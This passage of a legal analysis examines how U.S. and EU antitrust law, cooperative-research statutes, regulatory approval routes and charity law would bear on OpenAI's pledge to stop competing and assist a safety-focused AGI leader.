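*American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) is the main warning that a joint venture may not shield its members from antitrust law. The league's 32 teams each owned their own name and logo but licensed them through a jointly owned company. In 2000 the teams let the company grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok the sole right to make caps for all of them for ten years. American Needle, which had been making caps for the teams, lost its licence and sued. The lower courts treated the teams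 as a single company. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because each team was a separate business with its own profits and could have competed to license its logo. Sharing the joint company's profits did not change that, since otherwise any cartel could escape the law by selling through a company its members owned.

OpenAI and the leader would also keep their own models, brands and investors. If the venture's board voted that OpenAI should stop selling ChatGPT, a court could treat the vote as an agreement between two competitors. But the Supreme Court sent *American Needle* back to be judged under the rule of reason, because football teams must cooperate to some extent. A venture with real joint work might be judged the same way, though the companies would still have to justify the vote.

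Joint research can also be a way of slowing a technology down. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over a joint programme, begun in the 1950s, to develop equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. It alleged that they had agreed to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted. The carmakers settled. OpenAI would have a much better reason for delay, but a contract that set release dates for both laboratories would look uncomfortably similar to the agreement alleged in that case.

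### The cooperative research statute

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* gives research ventures some protection from antitrust claims. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993 and standards bodies in 2004. When a company is sued for making or carrying out a joint venture contract, courts must apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule and consider competition in research as well as in products. They must also consider worldwide capacity where appropriate, which would let OpenAI count Chinese laboratories among the leader's remaining competitors.

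The definition of a joint venture is broad and includes systematic study, experimental testing, exchanging research information and producing goods or services. Felstead thinks it would cover laboratories that design tests together or share measures of how robust a model is. Sematech, a consortium that 14 American chipmakers set up in 1987, is typical of what Congress had in mind. Its members did research at a shared plant in Texas and continued to sell competing chips.

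However, the Act requires a contract. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Act will generally not help AI laboratories work together, because formal contracts often do not suit fast-moving collaboration. This criticism is fair when engineers at two companies need to discuss a new threat the same afternoon. It matters less for the pledge, because OpenAI always expected to negotiate an agreement with the leader.

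### Why the Act would not protect the promise to stop

Section 4301(b) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code lists eight kinds of activity that do not count as part of a joint venture. The third includes any agreement "to restrict or require participation" by one of the partners in "other research and development activities". That describes the "stop competing" half of the pledge almost exactly. If OpenAI promised the leading project that it would not train its own frontier models, it would be restricting its research outside the venture, and the Act would not protect the promise.

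The one exception is for limits reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of secrets that a partner contributed or of the venture's results. It would cover limits on the 300 researchers who had seen the leader's methods. To justify closing OpenAI's whole laboratory, the companies would have to show that no lesser limit would keep the secrets safe.

This exception is narrower than the ancillary restraint test, under which a court could ask whether the joint work needed the halt for any good reason. The last item on Congress's list is similar to that test, since it exempts limits reasonably required for the venture's purpose, but Congress made it subject to the separate rule on outside research. So OpenAI could not rely on the Act by arguing that AGI is safer without a race, or that the leader would only work with a company that had stopped competing. That refusal would help OpenAI only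 if the leader had feared for its secrets.

The word "require" creates another problem. OpenAI would want the leader to promise to spend the extra time on safety testing. A promise to test in its own laboratory would be a requirement to carry out other research, which Congress also excluded. The companies could fix this by making the tests part of the venture.

An agreement to withdraw ChatGPT would be even harder to protect. Congress separately excluded agreements that allocate a market, limit what a partner produces outside the venture, or restrict which of its own products a partner provides, and it made no exception for agreements with a safety purpose. OpenAI also could not get protection for a promise to license its existing models only to the leader, unless that was necessary to protect secrets.

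Felstead sees the exclusion of output restrictions as the main gap in the Act. He suggests that Congress allow these restrictions when they are clearly linked to reducing risk, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. The discovery of a new vulnerability or dangerous capability could trigger them, for example. He is mainly concerned with pauses, and his 2025 paper omits the exclusion on outside research when it quotes the list. Congress would have to change that exclusion too before the Act could protect the pledge. Even then, the pledge would fit his amendment badly, because it is triggered by a competitor's progress towards AGI rather than the discovery of a danger, and OpenAI's exit has no end date.

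An excluded promise loses the Act's protection, so a court could apply the per se rule to it, but exclusion does not itself make the promise illegal. The Act's wording suggests that it would still protect the rest of the venture. In that respect the Act is more lenient than the EU block exemption, but it is stricter about promises to give up competing research during the joint project.

### Notification and damages

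Courts would judge the venture under the rule of reason even if the companies filed nothing. To limit the damages they might owe, the companies would have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC within 90 days of signing. The notice must name the partners and describe the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a summary in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The limit on damages begins on publication, or after 30 days if no summary has been published. The agencies keep the other details confidential. They do not approve the venture, and the companies could not use the agencies' silence as a defence in court.

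If customers sue after a notice covering the conduct has taken effect, they can recover only their actual losses, plus interest and legal fees, instead of the usual triple damages. Defendants can recover their own legal fees if the claim was frivolous.

Suppose the arrangement allowed the leader to overcharge 20 million subscribers by $2 a month for a year. The subscribers would lose $480 million, and triple damages would be $1.44 billion. If the notice covered the conduct, the companies would owe the $480 million plus about $80 million in interest, assuming 4 per cent over four years. The notice would therefore have saved them almost $900 million.

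They would save that much only if the whole overcharge came from the joint research. If the price rose because OpenAI had promised to stop competing, subscribers could still claim the $1.44 billion. Economists might instead conclude that $1.50 of the $2 came from OpenAI's exit and 50 cents from the protected research. The exit would then have cost subscribers $360 million, which triples to $1.08 billion, and the research would add $120 million, for a total of $1.2 billion before interest. Separating the two causes would be difficult, and both the companies and the subscribers would have a lot of money at stake.

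A venture that goes beyond research into production must meet two more conditions for the limit on damages to cover the production. Its main facilities must be in the United States, and everyone who controls a partner must be American or come from a country that treats American companies equally in such ventures. A joint laboratory that ran its models mostly in foreign data centres could therefore fail to qualify.

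### The missing guidelines

OpenAI's lawyers would naturally have looked to the 2000 guidelines for the government's view of such a venture. But the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew them in December 2024 and told companies to rely on the statutes and court decisions instead, as the law firm Williams Mullen notes. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal, which Felstead took as a sign that the FTC might want to write new guidelines.

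The agencies began an inquiry on 23 February 2026 to ask what guidance would be useful (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*). They later extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May (Department of Justice, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026).

One of the comments came from Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel now at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, asked the agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures are good for competition. He wanted them to say that they would ordinarily not challenge a venture if it was limited to research, testing and development before a product goes on sale, its restrictions were reasonably necessary,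 and the partners safeguarded unrelated sensitive information and remained free to compete in selling products. The agencies are unlikely to adopt anything much friendlier to AI companies, and his proposal would still not cover a venture in which OpenAI promised to withdraw ChatGPT.

The agencies do not seem to have issued new guidelines by early December 2026. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The same month, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that American regulators were already showing scepticism about an exemption. In mid-November, most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still wanted guidance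 from the agencies, though one doubted that the current ones would do it well.

OpenAI would therefore have to rely on the statute and the cases when designing its venture. New guidelines would probably make it easier for the companies to approve a venture for testing models internally. They would be unlikely to help with the promise to stop competing, since the old guidelines allowed such a promise only where it was reasonably necessary to the joint work.

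### Three designs

| Design | What OpenAI would stop | Legal risk in the United States | How far it keeps the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only venture | Nothing, apart from limits on staff who learn secrets | Low, and the Act covers most of it | Assists in part, does not stop |
| Full research venture | Its separate frontier training, because the staff and chips move to a joint laboratory | High, and close to that of a merger if the venture is permanent | Mostly, though OpenAI becomes a partner in building AGI |
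| Exit plus venture | All frontier training, and perhaps ChatGPT | Very high, because the exit is outside the Act | Fully, if the contract survives |

In the safety-only venture, the companies would test each other's systems and share methods, and OpenAI would lend chips for the work. OpenAI already does a milder version of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. But lawyers may be cautious even about a low-risk project. Just Security reports that the Forum's director testified that its members had been careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

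The full research venture would end the race between the two companies. They could avoid the Act's exclusion for limits on outside research by not promising to stop training elsewhere. OpenAI would be free to resume its own training, but its staff and chips would be in the joint laboratory. Each company should also sell the resulting models separately, because the Act does not cover joint selling. A plaintiff could still argue that the companies had an unwritten understanding not to resume separate training, and an agency would look at the size of the whole venture.

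A leader that expected to build AGI alone would also have little reason to give OpenAI a share in running its laboratory. And a laboratory with both companies' chips might reach AGI sooner, although the pledge was meant to leave more time for safety work. A founding contract that required the laboratory to go slowly would give a plaintiff the same kind of evidence that the Justice Department alleged against the carmakers.

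In the exit plus venture, the leader would keep its laboratory while OpenAI closed its own and joined the leader in safety work. This design is the closest to what OpenAI wrote in 2018 and the hardest to defend. The safety work could continue without the exit, so a court would probably judge the exit separately, perhaps under the per se rule. It might void the promise to stop competing but allow the venture, leaving OpenAI with the safety-only design and facing a claim for triple damages.

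OpenAI could try to get the same result by forming a safety-only venture and later deciding on its own to stop training. The contract should say that both companies remain free to train whatever they like, and the venture should work the same way whether or not OpenAI stops. OpenAI's position would be stronger if the venture had already run for a year or two while the companies competed, since that would suggest that the halt was not part of the deal. But it would also prove that the venture could work without a halt, so OpenAI could hardly claim later that a binding promise to stop was necessary.

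## Who could approve the arrangement and who could sue

Companies unsure whether a contract is lawful can ask an authority before signing. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, notes that the existing avenues give AI companies different degrees of protection and oversight. The main ones for a stop-and-assist contract are a letter from the Justice Department, an opinion from the FTC, an agreement under a Cold War defence statute, and informal guidance from the European Commission. Congress could also pass a new law.

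### A letter from the Justice Department

Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, companies describe in writing what they plan to do. The Antitrust Division then replies that it does or does not currently intend to sue, or declines to answer. The regulation leaves this decision to the head of the Division, but a more senior official might now make it in practice. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the Division in mid-2026, without a formal announcement.

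The regulation sets no deadline, and reviews usually take months, but the Division can be much faster. In March 2020 it promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within a week, and in early April it cleared a plan by McKesson and other medical suppliers to coordinate deliveries of masks and gowns. But those suppliers were trying to get more goods to customers, at the government's request.

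A favourable letter would do most to protect OpenAI's executives. The Department keeps the right to change its mind, but its regulation states that it has never brought a criminal case over a cleared plan when the companies had disclosed everything. The letter would not bind the FTC, the states, customers or the European Commission.

OpenAI could not request a business review letter about the pledge today, because the Justice Department's Antitrust Division reviews only specific plans, and there is no leading project or contract yet. By the time OpenAI had both, it would expect AGI within about two years, and a slow review could take up much of that time. The Department also publishes requests along with its answers, so a request would reveal which competitor OpenAI thought was about to succeed.

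The Division would probably clear a safety-only venture. In 2014 it cleared a plan by CyberPoint, a security company, to run a platform where businesses would share information about cyberattacks, partly because the members would not exchange prices or business plans. The Division would be much less likely to clear a contract under which a leading laboratory would close.

Asking for approval carries a small legal risk, since the plaintiffs in *Buist* are already using AI companies' talk of an antitrust waiver against the companies. OpenAI could avoid most of that risk by waiting for an answer before acting.

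### An opinion from the FTC

The FTC's commissioners can issue an advisory opinion on a plan that raises a new or important question, and its staff can advise on others. The FTC has no fixed deadline for responding. If the commissioners approved the contract and later changed their minds, they would not act against OpenAI for what it had done in good faith, as long as it had disclosed all the facts and stopped promptly when told. Advice from the staff gives less protection, because the commissioners can disregard it.

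The FTC normally refuses to give an opinion if it would first need an extensive investigation. Judging whether a laboratory is two years from AGI, and whether OpenAI's exit would make it safer, would surely require one. The agency also refuses if it is already investigating the same conduct. On 14 October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. That is a consumer protection inquiry, so it would not formally rule out an opinion on a contract between them.

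OpenAI would also be making its request to the FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

### A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers the strongest protection under existing law. It lets the federal government bring competitors into a "voluntary agreement" that serves national defence, a term the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that carry out such an agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims, including claims by customers and under state law. They must prove that their conduct falls within the agreement, and they lose the defence if they acted in order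 to violate antitrust law.

The government has to sponsor the agreement, and officials supervise the meetings. In May 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on an agreement for making and distributing medical supplies, and the agreement took effect that August. These agreements last five years and the government can renew them, so one would cover the pledge's two-year horizon.

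Before an agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find that the government could not reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose in a way that harms competition less. This requirement would be the main legal obstacle for the pledge, because OpenAI could stop competing on its own and lend the leader a testing team. The two companies would have to explain why the government also needed a binding promise. They might argue that the leader would slow down only if it knew that OpenAI could not start competing again.

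The political obstacle is probably larger. A White House official, Ryan Baasch, said in March that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). An administration that takes this view is unlikely to sponsor an agreement under which one of those labs stops competing.

Less formal government support, such as a friendly phone call from the White House, would not protect OpenAI or the other company. In the 1930s, big oil companies bought surplus petrol to keep its price from falling, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court said the oil companies would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme.

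### Guidance from the European Commission

Until 2004, companies could submit an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an exemption. Now they must judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3), but the Commission can still issue an informal guidance letter on a new question. It can decline to answer and has no deadline. It issued the first two letters under its current rules in July 2025. In one, it told port operators that they could jointly buy electric machines for moving containers.

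The Commission normally does not fine a company that relies on a guidance letter in good faith. But the letter does not bind courts or national competition authorities, so a judge could still find the contract void and customers could claim damages. OpenAI would also find the Commission hard to persuade. Law360 reported in September that the EU's antitrust chief thinks competition between AI companies mitigates risk, which is the opposite of the charter's view.

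### A new statute

Congress could protect the companies from every American plaintiff. In 1970, a year after the Tucson newspapers lost in *Citizen Publishing*, it passed the Newspaper Preservation Act, which legalised existing arrangements like theirs and allowed new ones if the Attorney General approved them and one of the newspapers was likely to fail. Congress could similarly let an official approve a stop-and-assist contract after hearing evidence about AGI.

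The exemptions that commentators have proposed would do less. Felstead suggests copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives an antitrust exemption to companies that share information about cyber threats. But that Act does not protect agreements to allocate a market or exchanges of information about future competitive plans. A similar law for AI would help laboratories warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it would not reduce the antitrust risk of OpenAI's promise to stop competing.

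In June, Felstead argued that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop when their models became too dangerous, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a statute soon. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, embedded outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. A law like that would slow every laboratory at once, which would remove much of the reason for the pledge but would not make the pledge lawful.

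*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. No exemption was in force when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued in September.

An American statute would not stop the European Commission from fining the same companies.

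### The exemption dispute of autumn 2026

The dispute grew out of Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The second of its three steps is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some useful forms of this coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He added that pacing did not mean halting model training.

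Soon after Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. In business, a moat is whatever protects an established company from new competitors, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to keep others out. The two accounts may describe different requests, or the companies may have asked for more in private than Amodei did in public.

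Critics of the administration were just as suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to organise safety talks until Washington has better leadership. So the companies could not easily have got their exemption by waiting for a change of government.

The antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel in November mostly preferred guidance to an exemption. Two recommended business review letters, and one of the two also suggested FTC advisory opinions, provided the agencies answered promptly. Another argued that guidance is better than a statute because the agencies can easily amend or withdraw it as the technology changes. That flexibility is sensible for safety standards, which companies can revise too, but it would be a serious weakness for the pledge. If OpenAI closed a laboratory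 in reliance on guidance that the agencies later withdrew, it could not quickly rebuild it.

Neither side of this dispute seems to have cited the pledge, though Felstead had discussed it in March, months before the dispute began. The companies had good reason to leave it out, because they were asking for permission to keep competing, but more slowly. Under the pledge, one of them would stop competing and strengthen another. An official who already suspected the companies of trying to keep out rivals would find much more to object to in the pledge.

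Altman has also given the authorities an argument against the arrangement. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that one of the two main dangers of AI was that it could concentrate power in too few hands, and that standards should not lock in established companies, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, which is the part of the pledge that needs nobody's approval.

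### Who could sue

| Plaintiff | What it could obtain |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | A court order ending the contract, criminal penalties, and triple damages if the federal government itself had overpaid |
| FTC | An order ending the contract, but rarely any money for customers |
| State attorneys general | A court order, triple damages for their residents, and penalties under state law |
| Customers | A court order, triple damages and legal fees |
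| Competing laboratories | The same, if they lost money because competition had weakened |
| Researchers | The same, if they earned less because fewer laboratories were bidding for them |
| European Commission | Fines and an order ending the contract |

Federal approval would not stop states from suing. In 1988 the FTC allowed American Stores to buy Lucky Stores, a competing supermarket chain, on condition that it sold some shops. California sued the next day. The Supreme Court held in *California v. American Stores* (1990) that a state can ask a court to break up a merger even after the FTC has accepted it. Felstead likewise warns that state attorneys general are not bound by federal decisions not to sue. *OpenAI Report Card* says that ten state attorneys general have already asked the US securities regulator to look into Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

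Lawsuits by customers would probably cost the companies the most. Customers could sue without waiting for an agency to act, and a court would triple any damages unless the companies had filed a notice under the cooperative research statute. Federal law generally limits these claims to people who bought directly from one of the companies. A business that pays for access to the leader's models could sue for damages, but its own customers usually could not. California and many other states let these indirect buyers sue under state law.

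OpenAI could be liable for overcharges it never collected. Each party to an illegal agreement is liable for the whole loss, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* (1981) that a defendant who pays cannot make the others contribute. In the earlier example of a $480 million overcharge, the subscribers could collect the entire $1.44 billion in triple damages from OpenAI, even if the leader had paid it nothing to leave the market and had kept the whole overcharge. OpenAI would need a contract clause that assigns responsibility for the damages.

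Competing laboratories would have a weak case, because OpenAI's exit would give them more customers. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), a company bought failing bowling alleys and kept them open, and competitors sued for the profits they would have made if the alleys had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because antitrust law does not compensate a business for having to compete. A laboratory whose only complaint was that OpenAI's help had strengthened the leading project would have the same difficulty. It would have a stronger case if OpenAI had been selling it chips or access to models and had cut it off as part of the deal.

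Researchers are less obvious plaintiffs. If two of the few laboratories that hire frontier researchers stopped competing for them, salaries would probably fall. Courts accept that workers can sue over this, and researchers at OpenAI would have access to its internal documents.

### Criminal exposure

Breaking section 1 is a felony. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. A court can raise a fine to twice the gain or loss from the crime, which would be $960 million in the example above.

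The Justice Department reserves criminal charges for price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation, and a stop-and-assist contract could look like market allocation. But prosecutors have usually gone after secret agreements, and the Antitrust Division's manual advises against criminal charges in cases that raise truly novel questions. A contract that OpenAI had published and defended on safety grounds would almost certainly lead to a civil case instead. The risk of criminal charges would be greater if the two companies exchanged private assurances, or if OpenAI took a large secret payment.

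The charter could still hurt OpenAI if prosecutors did bring charges. In 2022 a jury acquitted DaVita, a dialysis company, of agreeing with other employers not to recruit each other's staff. The judge had told jurors they could convict only if the companies had meant to allocate the market, and prosecutors could not prove it. In a case against OpenAI, prosecutors could cite the charter's published promise to "stop competing" as evidence of intent.

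### Charity law against antitrust law

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's charitable mission and enforce antitrust law. In theory, either could question OpenAI's failure to keep its pledge and then, if OpenAI kept it, bring an antitrust suit.

Charity law would not require OpenAI to break antitrust law. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left money for a school that would admit only poor white boys without fathers. In 1968 a federal court ordered the school to admit Black boys, and the school continued to follow the rest of Girard's wishes. Courts would similarly keep OpenAI's mission and drop any means of pursuing it that the law forbids. The universities in the *Brown University* case also had charitable missions, and the court still applied the Sherman Act to them.

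OpenAI's directors must put its mission first on safety questions, but Delaware company law does not let them knowingly make the company break the law, however good the reason. A Delaware judge wrote in a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors who signed a contract after OpenAI's lawyers told them it was illegal could be personally liable.

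The two bodies of law conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI could keep part of the pledge without breaking antitrust law. It could decide on its own to stop competing, and it could publish its safety research. An attorney general could therefore argue that the mission requires those steps once a careful competitor is close to AGI. That argument would be hard to win, because the pledge is in OpenAI's charter of principles, not its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI has also dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

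The attorneys general made OpenAI publish the charter as a condition of letting the restructuring go ahead. States can shield private companies from federal antitrust law, but this condition would shield OpenAI only if it met the two requirements the Supreme Court set in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must have clearly expressed a policy of replacing competition, and its officials must actively supervise what the companies do.

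The condition meets neither requirement. No legislature has decided that AI companies should stop competing, and a law granting only general powers is not enough. In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to exempt a Georgia hospital merger from antitrust law because the state had given the local hospital authority only a general power to acquire hospitals. California's officials do not supervise any contract between OpenAI and a competitor, and their memorandum reserves the state's right to sue over other matters. An attorney general who demanded the pledge and then sued over it would look inconsistent, but the other states, the federal agencies and OpenAI's customers would not have that problem.

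A state legislature could do more. Tennessee and Virginia passed laws allowing hospitals to merge under state supervision, and in 2018 two competing systems used them to form Ballad Health, over objections from the FTC's staff. Both states approved the terms and monitor prices and quality. California could try a similar law for AI laboratories, but Ballad serves a region on the border of the two states that approved it, while OpenAI sells to the whole country. Other states would have good reason to challenge a law that let California decide how many frontier laboratories their residents could buy from.
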